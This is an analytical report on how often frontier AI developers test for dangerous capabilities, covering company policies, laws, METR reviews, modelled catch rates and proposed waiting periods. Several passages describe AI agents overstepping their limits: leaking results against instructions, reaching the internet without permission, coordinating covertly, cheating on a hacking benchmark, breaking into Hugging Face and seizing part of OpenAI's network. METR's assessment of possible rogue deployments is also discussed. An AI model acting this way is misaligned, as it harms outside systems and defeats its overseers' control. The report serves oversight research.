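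In October 2024 Anthropic admitted to several lapses. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and some lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, the tests weren't designed to establish the sixfold buffer. A three-day delay hardly matters when a window lasts months, but the missing buffer is more serious because without it nobody can say how long the window is.

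Anthropic then extended the calendar interval from three months to six and kept the fourfold trigger. In the policy's change log, Anthropic explains that testing every three months had pushed teams to test often instead of testing more thoroughly and improving their methods. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, saying the science of evaluations was too immature to support a precise figure.

The next table estimates how much the longer interval reduced the time available to respond. It assumes that Anthropic kept the sixfold buffer and that the window closes once effective compute has grown sixfold. The growth rates are illustrative. The last two columns show the time left to respond if the test comes as late as the rule allows.

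| Yearly growth in effective compute | Months until the buffer runs out | Months left under the 2023 rule | Months left under the 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 9.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 |
| 30-fold | 6.3 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| 100-fold | 4.7 | 1.7 | 1.1 |

The fast response estimated earlier takes seven weeks (1.6 months). That would have been quick enough under the 2023 rule even at hundredfold growth, though barely, but under the 2024 rule only at tenfold growth. The slow response takes 17 weeks (3.9 months), which would have been quick enough only under the 2023 rule at tenfold growth.

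Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contains the last full version of the six-month rule. Anthropic first ran a quick preliminary check, and a model needed comprehensive testing only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model tested that way. A model qualified if it showed a fourfold gain in effective compute, which Anthropic judged by performance on automated tests in risky domains. A better-trained model could therefore qualify without a larger training run. A model also qualified after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools. Anthropic used calendar time for these because it had no way to measure their effect.

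Anthropic aimed to finish the tests and reach a decision within about a month, which is between the three weeks and the eight weeks assumed earlier for the same steps. If a model came out just below a threshold, the executive in charge of the policy could also order the next test before another fourfold gain. For cyberattack ability, Anthropic promised only to test either before or after deployment.

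Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the test dates with risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report must include test results for every model it covers, but the policy sets no interval between tests.

The rewrite also introduced a 30-day rule for models used only inside the company. Once Anthropic determines that such a model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models, it has 30 days to publish a discussion of those risks. The policy doesn't limit how long the determination may take, but the words "could pose" suggest that suspicion is enough to start the 30 days. Under a similar rule for hacking, OpenAI's 30 days for Astra would probably have started with the first warning on 6 August, almost four weeks before OpenAI confirmed the Critical level.

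Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was still its August risk report. Under version 3.4, a risk report describes the company's models as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, which is meant to make the reports more thorough without Anthropic having to add last-minute developments. As a result, a model that goes into internal use the day after one coverage date may not appear in a report for about seven months, unless it is risky enough for the 30-day rule.

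That rule has also become narrower. In February it applied to risks from any of the policy's capability thresholds, including those for chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 limits it to misaligned models in high-stakes settings and to automated research and development. Neither version lists hacking, where capabilities seem to have advanced fastest.

Outsiders no longer have a date by which to expect Anthropic's next test, but this doesn't show that Anthropic tests less than it used to. Its August report has a section on reviewing models before internal deployment, and it still publishes test results with new models.

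### Google's adjustable buffer and OpenAI's release tests

Google DeepMind also started with numerical intervals, aiming in May 2024 to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no such intervals. Google now promises a full assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It may skip that assessment for low-risk deployments, such as access for a few trusted testers, if the responsible managers judge the remaining risk acceptable.

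A later version of the same model needs another full assessment only if it is materially more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the model safe enough. Google checks for such gains at the end of each run of post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a finished product.

It measures them against the last version that had a full assessment. This is a strength because small updates, like the six in the earlier example, would eventually add up to a gain large enough to count.

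Google's alert thresholds fit the definition used in earlier sections. If faster progress makes the buffer between the alert threshold and the critical level seem inadequate, Google may test more often or change the threshold. But the size of the buffer depends on when the next assessment will take place, and Google doesn't commit to a date, so outsiders can't check whether the buffer is large enough.

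Google can also move the alert threshold after a model reaches it, if staff conclude that the model is still far from the critical level. That may be a sensible response to a false alarm, but doubling the threshold would shorten the warning by more than four months at METR's doubling time of 131 days.

Version 3.1 introduced "tracked capability levels", which are set below the critical ones and cover significant rather than severe harm. They give Google an earlier point for considering safeguards. So far they exist for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for AI research and misalignment, but not for hacking.

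OpenAI made a similar change. Its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, promised tests at every doubling of effective compute during training. That means a test every 3.6 months if effective compute grows tenfold a year, or every 1.8 months if it grows hundredfold, so this was the tightest compute trigger of the three. The April 2025 version dropped it and instead ties assessments to new frontier models, major changes in how people can use a model, and updates that turn out unexpectedly capable. The framework also applies to important AI agents that only OpenAI's staff use, if they are much more capable than earlier systems. It sets no maximum time between tests.

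These flexible rules depend on somebody noticing that progress has sped up. Anthropic probably has better data on its own progress than anybody else, but Zinner reports that in a securities filing on 26 October 2026, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. In a filing a week later, it added that this had already happened.

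### A comparison of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, quoted in earlier sections, compares these commitments across companies. Researchers at the non-profit SaferAI graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary commitment). One researcher did the initial scoring for most criteria, another did it for the governance criteria, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

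One criterion concerns how often a company tests for dangerous capabilities.

| Company | Score for test frequency | Commitment, where the study describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025 policy) | 100% | Fixed time and growth in compute |
| Naver | 90% | Every three months, or after a sixfold rise in performance |
| Microsoft | 75% | At least every six months |
| G42 | 50% | Internal reports on test results at least every six months |
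| Magic | 50% | |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | |
| Amazon, Cohere, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI, xAI | 0% | |

A company can test a great deal and still score badly here, partly because of the researchers' earlier objection to schedules that wait for a noticeable jump. A promise to test when a model seems much better leaves the date to the company's judgement.

Anthropic received the only full score for test frequency, but the study assessed its policy before the February 2026 rewrite, which removed the rule that earned the score. Naver's commitment is now the strictest in the table, unless Naver has changed its policy too. Test frequency makes up only 1.25% of the total score under the study's weights, so even a fall from 100% to zero would lower Anthropic's overall result of 34%, the highest of the twelve, by little more than one percentage point.

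The study has two limits for judging testing schedules. It grades written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. It also gives a company credit for naming an interval, whether or not that interval is short enough.

### What the laws require

European and American rules mostly leave the test interval to the companies. The table separates the duties to test from the duties to report.

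| Rule | When a test is due | When a report is due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | A full assessment before a model goes on the EU market, and lighter tests at trigger points that the company chooses | An updated report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
| California's SB 53 | No date set by law | With each new frontier model; every three months for assessments of internal use, unless the company sets another reasonable schedule |
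| New York's RAISE Act | No date set by law | Within 72 hours of learning of a safety incident |

The European code, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to setting a testing schedule. Companies that sign must define and justify trigger points for lighter tests throughout a model's life. These can depend on time, training compute, stages of development or new tools, among other things. A company could adopt all the triggers recommended in the previous section, but it could also choose much weaker ones and defend them to the EU's AI Office.

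The six-month reports have two sensible exceptions. A company doesn't need to update a report if the model's abilities and uses haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. The second exception could delay an update while capabilities are rising quickly, but the company would have to assess the new model before putting it on the market, so the gap is short if the release happens on time.

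California's law is unusual in covering internal use. By default, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Because the duty is to summarise assessments, a company that hasn't made one since its last summary has little new to send.

Under SB 53, a company that breaks its own published framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fines make written commitments more credible, but they also give companies a reason to avoid exact dates. Running a test three days late breaks a promise to test every three months, but it is much harder to show that a company has broken a promise to test "as appropriate". A legal maximum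 interval between tests would remove the advantage of vague wording, because every large developer would have a date to meet. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for SB 53, so its legal duties don't all depend on the wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline starts after something has gone wrong, so it would mainly reveal interval cases, the dangerous capabilities that surface between scheduled tests. That is still useful, because a company can't tell how many dangerous capabilities its tests have missed unless it learns of these cases.

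At the federal level, testing before release remains voluntary. The 30 days of government access under the June 2026 executive order are for testing one model and don't determine when the next test takes place. The order also doesn't require a company to wait before building a stronger model, a requirement that *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes.

### Reviewing companies by date

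METR has tried a different arrangement, in which outside reviews happen on scheduled dates. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that ran from 16 February to 16 March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared private information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving.

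METR assessed whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It looked at whether the agents had the ability, whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

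METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and it planned to repeat the assessment periodically, whether or not anyone had released anything. This addresses a weakness of tests tied to releases. The assessment covered models that had been in internal use for weeks, even if the company had no plans to sell them. Staff also couldn't avoid a review by classing an update as minor, because the review date didn't depend on how they classed it.

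The pilot had weaker guarantees than a binding review would need. Any company could leave without the public finding out before it approved the use of its private information. Companies could also have that information removed or anonymized. METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with them, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither fully defensible nor important to its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR considers an improvement on earlier arrangements.

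METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. If it took place in November, the interval would be about eight months. Reviews that far apart may be enough to follow slow trends in how companies use AI, but a capability could appear and go into use between them.

Outside reviews also take time to finish. METR published its review of Anthropic's risk report on automated research on 5 November 2026. Zinner notes that the review considered whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, so the public got an independent judgement 113 days after that date. Five days after the review was published, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold.

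### Would these intervals catch a capability in time?

The three periods that appear most often in these rules are six months, three months and 30 days. The formulas from earlier sections can be used to assess each one. The calculation treats each period as a test interval, even where the rule requires only reporting.

Ability doubles every 131 days under slow growth and every 45 days under fast growth, both based on the METR estimates given earlier. With the illustrative fourfold margin used before, the window lasts 262 days and 90 days respectively. The test has an assumed sensitivity of 70%, and misses are independent. In the rows marked "equal", all windows are assumed to have exactly the length given above, while in those marked "varying", window lengths follow an exponential distribution with that mean.

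| Growth | Response time | Window lengths | Every 6 months | Every 3 months | Every 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7 weeks | Equal | 74% | 93% | 100% |
| Slow | 7 weeks | Varying | 49% | 62% | 75% |
| Slow | 17 weeks | Equal | 55% | 82% | 100% |
| Slow | 17 weeks | Varying | 38% | 48% | 57% |
| Fast | 7 weeks | Equal | 16% | 32% | 78% |
| Fast | 7 weeks | Varying | 18% | 29% | 44% |
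| Fast | 17 weeks | Equal | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast | 17 weeks | Varying | 8% | 13% | 20% |

A six-month interval doesn't reach 90% in any row. A three-month interval does only if growth is slow, the response is fast and the windows are predictable. Even monthly tests don't reach 90% if growth is fast.

These figures are based only on the calendar interval and exclude tests before release. Besides its six-month rule, Anthropic also required testing after a fourfold increase in effective compute, so its actual interval would have been shorter than six months whenever effective compute grew more than 16-fold a year.

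The next table gives the longest interval between tests that would catch 90% of capabilities in time if all windows were the same length. The last column shows the largest share that any testing frequency could catch in time if window lengths varied.

| Growth | Response time | Longest interval that reaches 90%, equal windows | Ceiling, varying windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 7 weeks | About 15 weeks | 83% |
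| Slow | 17 weeks | About 10 weeks | 63% |
| Fast | 7 weeks | About 20 days | 58% |
| Fast | 17 weeks | None | 27% |

If window lengths vary this much, no testing cadence reaches 90% in any of the four cases unless the company also responds faster. Even with continuous, perfect tests, it would need to respond within 28 days under slow growth and within nine days under fast growth.

As with the earlier formulas, the equal-window figures suit a company with regular planned releases. The varying-window figures are safer for hacking, where progress has come in large jumps.

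A 30-day publication rule can also delay warnings to people outside the company. Suppose a developer tests every 30 days under fast growth and takes three weeks to test, analyse and decide. It then waits 30 days to publish, and people who maintain other software need four weeks to strengthen their defences. The whole process takes 79 days, so a test must start in the first 11 days of the 90-day window to help them. The 30-day wait cuts their chance of a timely warning from 78% to 26%. Private notice on the day of the decision would help them far more than another round of tests.

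### The case for flexible timing

Developers have reasonable arguments against fixed dates. The best is that a strict deadline may force them to rush a test and do it badly. Anthropic reported that its three-day delay in 2024 gave staff time to refine their elicitation and produced better evaluations.

If growth is slow, the response takes seven weeks, windows vary in length and misses are independent, the formula gives a 62% chance of catching a capability in time with a test that has 70% sensitivity and is run every three months. A perfect test run every six months has a 60% chance, so under these assumptions no improvement in the test makes up for the longer interval.

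The result changes if the quarterly test always misses the same 30%, in which case it catches 49%. A slower test that cut this blind spot to 15% would catch 51% when run every six months. Weak elicitation tends to affect every run of a test, so Anthropic's decision in 2024 was at least defensible. Testing less often in exchange for a better test is harder to defend under fast growth, where the quarterly test with the 30% blind spot catches 26% and even a perfect six-monthly test catches only 25%.

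Fixed rules can also become outdated. Anthropic argues that tests chosen in advance may miss new risks or raise alarms far below the level that matters, and that its most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve each one. This is a good reason to leave specific tests out of a policy or law, but a weaker reason to leave out testing dates, because a company can change the test and keep the date.

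A flexible rule can give an earlier warning than any test. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of progress. On 10 November 2026, Zinner reports, Anthropic said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had said it did not consider the threshold met by its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, though it was uncertain. A rule based only on test results would not yet have been triggered. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, some of which Anthropic withheld, saying they could help other developers move faster.

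These arguments support letting developers test sooner, change their methods and act on forecasts, all of which are possible with a maximum gap between tests. Anthropic's 2025 policy set a maximum but let the company test earlier. A similar rule could also allow a short, documented extension when staff need it to fix a faulty test.

The maximum interval between tests would have to change with the rate of progress. If safeguards are ready within seven weeks, the equal-window figures above give a maximum of about 15 weeks under slow growth and 20 days under fast growth. Few companies could run full expert evaluations every 20 days, so most would need the two-stage testing described earlier. If safeguards take 17 weeks and growth is fast, the company has to delay use of the model instead. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that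 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November, which goes some way towards such a delay.

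## Checking whether the schedule worked, and acting when none is fast enough

A testing schedule depends on estimates of the window, the response time and the test's sensitivity. A developer can only learn how accurate those estimates were by reviewing real cases, as screening programmes do with interval cancers. The French bowel-cancer programme described earlier had 220 interval cancers to study. An AI developer may know of two or three interval cases, or none, so it has to learn more from each dangerous capability that turns up.

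### What to record about each capability

The four dates that matter are when the window opened, when the test that gave warning started, when safeguards started working, and when the company had planned to start using the model.

Suppose a window opened on 1 March, the test started on 20 April, the company planned a release for 1 July, and safeguards worked from 10 July. The lead time from the start of the test to the planned release was 72 days, but the response took 81 days from the same start, so the warning came nine days too late.

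The developer should also record how far past the alert threshold the model was when the test caught it. If ability doubles every $d$ days and tests are $T$ days apart, a model that was below the threshold at one test can be at most $T/d$ doublings above it at the next. With METR's 131-day doubling time and a test every 91 days, that is 0.69 doublings. If the alert threshold is a time horizon of 4 hours, a reliable test should therefore catch every model before its horizon passes about 6.5 hours. If a model first sets off the alert at 8 hours, either an earlier test missed the ability or the ability grew faster than the developer assumed, perhaps in one jump. One such case is enough to show a problem, so this measure is useful even when cases are few.

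Interval cases need more investigation. When one is found, the developer can use the best current methods to retest the model it had at the time of the last test, and search its own records for warnings.

| What the developer finds | What went wrong | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The model at the last test already had the capability | The test missed it | Elicitation, or the test itself |
| That model lacked it, but a later version or new tool added it | The next test came too late | The interval or the triggers |
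| No test covered the threat | The schedule had a gap | The list of threats |
| A test or monitor gave warning and nobody acted in time | The response was too slow | The rules for deciding |

Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, compares AI evaluation with chip-making. Engineers who measure wafers after every step, instead of testing only finished ones, learn which step failed while they can still act. Taylor, who set up the US government's centre for AI standards, thinks AI companies still mostly test at the end of development.

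Finding no interval cases is weak evidence that the schedule worked. If a developer's tests found five capabilities and no interval case came to light, the tests could still be missing up to 45% of capabilities, at 95% confidence, and more if some misses never become known.

Outsiders may have trouble making the count. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty starts when a model goes on the market. It may not cover an incident caused by a model that the company never releases. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, wants a legal duty to publish records of what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did.

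### Why an earlier warning may achieve nothing

A longer lead time does not prove that the schedule works. Treating it as proof would repeat the lead-time bias of cancer screening, where an earlier diagnosis can make patients seem to live longer even if they die no later.

Catalog of Bias' *Lead time bias* cites a study of women with breast cancer aged 80 or over. Five-year survival was 82% among women who had not gone for screening, 88% among those who went irregularly and 94% among those who went regularly. Some of that gap would appear even if screening had saved nobody, because screening starts the five-year count at an earlier diagnosis and because women who go for screening tend to be healthier. In a survey of 297 primary-care doctors, 76% wrongly took better survival as evidence that screening works.

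The same thing can happen in the example above. Suppose the company had run its test 30 days earlier, on 21 March, but the safeguards team still started work in May and finished on 10 July. The lead time would rise from 72 days to 102, but users would still have the capability for nine days without working safeguards.

Randomised trials avoid the bias by measuring time from when researchers assign people to the screening group or the comparison group, or by counting deaths. A developer can do something similar by counting the days on which people or AI agents used a dangerous capability with no working safeguards in place, and any harm that resulted. Testing earlier reduces the number of days only if somebody acts on the result.

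Comparisons between companies have the same weakness as the breast-cancer study. A company that tests often probably also has better security, so a low incident count wouldn't show that the tests were the cause.

### OpenAI's record in the summer of 2026

OpenAI has published enough dates to attempt such an audit. The relevant events are failures in a long-running model, the break-in at Hugging Face, and the finding that Astra might be at the Critical level for hacking.

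OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. During limited internal use, the model did things that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only inside the company. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, retrained the model and added monitoring that follows a whole session instead of single actions. OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before the post appeared.

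This is a failure of behaviour, so it isn't an interval case as defined here. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to persistence, since earlier models gave up when they met the same obstacles. But persistence also affects capability tests, because a model that gives up after ten minutes may look much weaker than one that keeps trying for a day. A finding like this is therefore a good reason to rerun the hacking tests with longer time limits.

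OpenAI then tested its new safeguards by replaying some of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. Other developers could do the same for any incident with good records, although a model may not behave the same way twice.

The Hugging Face break-in took longer. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except for the June alert, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

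| Date | What the AI agents did | What people knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Began to communicate without permission during training | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both problems in late May |
| 27 June | Continued | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation go on |
| 4–5 July | Caused an outage | OpenAI opened a security incident and began repairs |
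| 8 July | Regained internet access | OpenAI had finished the repairs and restarted its hacking tests |
| 9–13 July | Broke into outside systems, including Hugging Face's | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own network | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked its models to the break-in |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

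The full technical report followed on 26 August. According to Taylor, Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion five days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

The internal team's observation came about six weeks before the agents first broke into an outside system, and the June alert came 12 days before. Neither warning prevented the break-in. This is a real case of lead-time bias, because OpenAI did well if we count only lead time. It belongs in the last row of the audit table above, since a monitor gave warning and nobody acted in time. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

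OpenAI's staff finished the repairs on 8 July, but the agents were back on the internet the same day. A developer will underestimate its response time if it records a response as complete when the repairs are finished, rather than when they work.

Most of the activity in the break-in came from an internal research model similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved. If the research model was in fact at the Critical level, the break-in was an interval case for that threshold. OpenAI later called Astra the first model it had designated Critical, so the research model had no such rating when it broke into real companies. The break-in was not an interval case for the High threshold, because GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached it.

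The agents' ability to work together fits the definition better than the hacking skill of any single model, because it came to light through an incident. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they pooled their discoveries and divided up the work, which OpenAI says took them well beyond what any one agent might have achieved. A test that keeps agents apart can't measure that ability.

The test score would also have been a poor guide to what the agents could do. They were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. While stuck on tasks that may have had no solution, the agents got into a real company's production systems. Although the cheating concerns behaviour rather than capability, OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first disclosure that the incident implied that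 hacking abilities measured in tests carry over to real settings.

Tests did find Astra's hacking ability, so the interval between tests wasn't the problem, although the warning came after internal use had begun. When OpenAI published its preliminary conclusion on 7 August, it stressed that Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in.

Astra had reached the maximum score on ExploitBench, so it is hard to establish how far past the threshold it was. OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had leaked into the training data and built a replacement test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unknown flaws. But a comparison with Sol doesn't show when an earlier version of Astra first crossed the threshold.

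An auditor could judge OpenAI more favorably by treating the High rating as the alert threshold for Critical. OpenAI would then have had about six months' warning, counting from its first High model in February, and it says it strengthened its safeguards with every launch during that period. In its tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This improvement is better evidence that the warning helped than the length of the warning is, because it shows what OpenAI did with the time. However, OpenAI ran these tests itself, and they cover misuse by people, which was not the problem at Hugging Face.

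### What to do when the window is shorter than the response

A developer whose response takes longer than the window lasts has to respond faster, limit who uses the model, or slow development.

Building safeguards in advance removes the longest stage of the response. In the slow case estimated earlier, it shortens the response from 17 weeks to eight. Under fast growth, with a 90-day window and a monthly test of 70% sensitivity, this raises the chance of catching a capability in time from zero to 73%.

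OpenAI's new monitoring is an example of such a safeguard, but it uses a lot of computing power. In its August post on pacing, OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. For the most serious alerts, staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In June and July, it took 22 days from the first alert to stop the tests. Under the new rule, it should take about an hour if the monitor rates the activity as serious enough.

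That rule also reverses the burden of proof. Staff now need to show that the activity is harmless before they let the tests continue. On 27 June, they could let them continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to Astra when it tightened security before confirming the Critical rating. Assuming the capability until tests rule it out saves the weeks that analysis and a decision would take. It also makes an inconclusive test less dangerous, because the precautions stay in place. But a test that wrongly clears the model does as much damage as before, and every false alarm leaves the company with precautions it didn't need.

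*Widening access in stages* gives each group of users its own closing date. OpenAI first offered Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to extend them later through a programme for defenders. The long-running model shows why this can work. Few people were using it and OpenAI was watching, so OpenAI could withdraw access, fix the problems it had found and start again. But stages protect only against problems that spread as access widens, and the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in had no outside users.

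The remaining option is *slowing development*. After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer, until it had stronger evidence that the safeguards worked and that its models behaved as intended. That run restarted on 28 August, so the hold lasted 39 days if it began on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its models to the break-in. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

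Anthropic took a similar step, though no incident had prompted it. It moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company shifted staff to security and monitoring in that time and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

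### What a waiting period would buy

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a law requiring companies to wait before using any significantly more capable frontier model to help improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself.

For that one use of the model, a wait of $L$ days postpones the end of the window by $L$ days. A test gives warning in time if it starts within

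$$u \le W + L - R$$

days of the window's opening. The next table applies this to the fast-growth case from the previous section, in which the window lasts 90 days. The equal-window columns assume a test every 30 days with 70% sensitivity and independent misses. The ceilings assume that windows vary exponentially around 90 days before the wait is added, and that testing is continuous and perfect.

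| Wait | 7-week response, equal windows | 7-week response, ceiling | 17-week response, equal windows | 17-week response, ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 58% | 0% | 27% |
| 14 days | 88% | 68% | 0% | 31% |
| 60 days | 98% | 100% | 71% | 52% |
| 90 days | 99% | 100% | 91% | 72% |

The fast response takes seven weeks, so a company that tests a model on the first day of a 60-day wait can have safeguards ready before the wait ends. The wait helps a company with a slow response even more, because without it that company would catch nothing in time if windows were equal. A 14-day wait leaves enough time for testing and analysis in the fast case, but not for the decision or the safeguards.

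These figures are optimistic in one respect, because the company would test the same model several times during the wait, and repeated tests tend to miss the same things. If they always miss the same 30%, the equal-window figures can't exceed 70%. Waiting would then not help a company with a fast response, which already reaches 70% without it, but a 60-day wait would still take a company with a slow response from zero to 70%.

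The waiting rule also covers only the use of AI to improve AI. It wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during tests. For hacking and biological weapons, the benefit would come from the rest of Amodei's plan, which includes mandatory testing and would let the government block dangerous releases and training runs.

A second, less direct benefit is that if companies do their research with older models, progress should slow down and later windows should last longer. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports estimates of this effect from the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. For a 14-day wait, the delays are about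 two and four weeks, respectively. The estimates are highly uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model, so their result isn't independent evidence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. The delay is longer than the wait, presumably because the wait applies to each new generation of models. The delay is limited because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

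### Is the wait too weak?

Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown Lifland thinks is necessary, so Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate an international agreement.

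Amodei and Lifland disagree about the response time, $R$. If safeguards for the next model take weeks or a few months, a wait of 60 to 90 days is about right. If nobody knows how to build them, the response time is years, and the table's figures for 7 and 17 weeks don't apply. For hacking by outsiders, companies have built filters and access controls in weeks, so Amodei's numbers look reasonable. For a system that designs its own successors, we have no record from which to estimate a response time, and Lifland's objection is much harder to answer.

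Amodei replies that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits of AI are large. The agency could also lengthen the wait after seeing how the first waits worked. Lifland agrees that even Anthropic's 14 days are useful practice.

The two also differ about Anthropic's postponed training run. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days (probably a slight underestimate), since the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Both can be right, because Amodei is talking about how far the delay sets Anthropic back and Lifland about how much it slows AI progress.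 Neither figure measures what the company did with the time. If the security work means that the next response takes six weeks instead of ten, the delay was worth far more than three days.

The AI Futures Project prefers to limit computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the rapid acceleration they fear by a year, which they say is probably still not enough. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) finds that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and that combining the two is best. The cap slows progress immediately, and the waiting period keeps a gap between the newest model and the one doing the research.

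A cap slows growth, which lengthens every window a little, while a wait gives staff a fixed period to test each new model and respond, even if the estimate of growth was wrong.

A wait of fixed length can end before safeguards are ready. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed instead that laboratories prove their safeguards work before crossing the next capability threshold. The wait would then last as long as the response takes, but somebody would have to judge the proof under pressure from a company eager to proceed. A fixed 60-day wait is much easier to enforce. A law could combine the two by requiring a wait of at least 60 days that ends only when the safeguards work.

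### Is it too burdensome?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that suit the large companies that asked for them. He argues that big laboratories can afford the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

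This is a serious objection to mandatory audits and evaluators inside companies, which may cost small companies nearly as much as large ones. It is a weaker objection to the waiting period. Amodei would apply the wait only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities, and only when a company uses them to improve future frontier models, so it would not affect a business that adapts a small model to sort its invoices. But if Congress defined "frontier" or "significantly" loosely, the wait could cover the companies Sacks has in mind.

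VandeHei and Allen mention a different reply: safety advocates have long worried about small models too, particularly those that people can download and alter. The two replies are hard to combine, because if small models are dangerous, exempting them leaves a gap, and covering them brings back Sacks's objection. The exemption seems right for the waiting period, where the concern is whether a model can speed up frontier research. Downloadable models that could help with weapons need testing before release, whatever their size.

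Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval and says companies worried about the pace are free to slow down on their own. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

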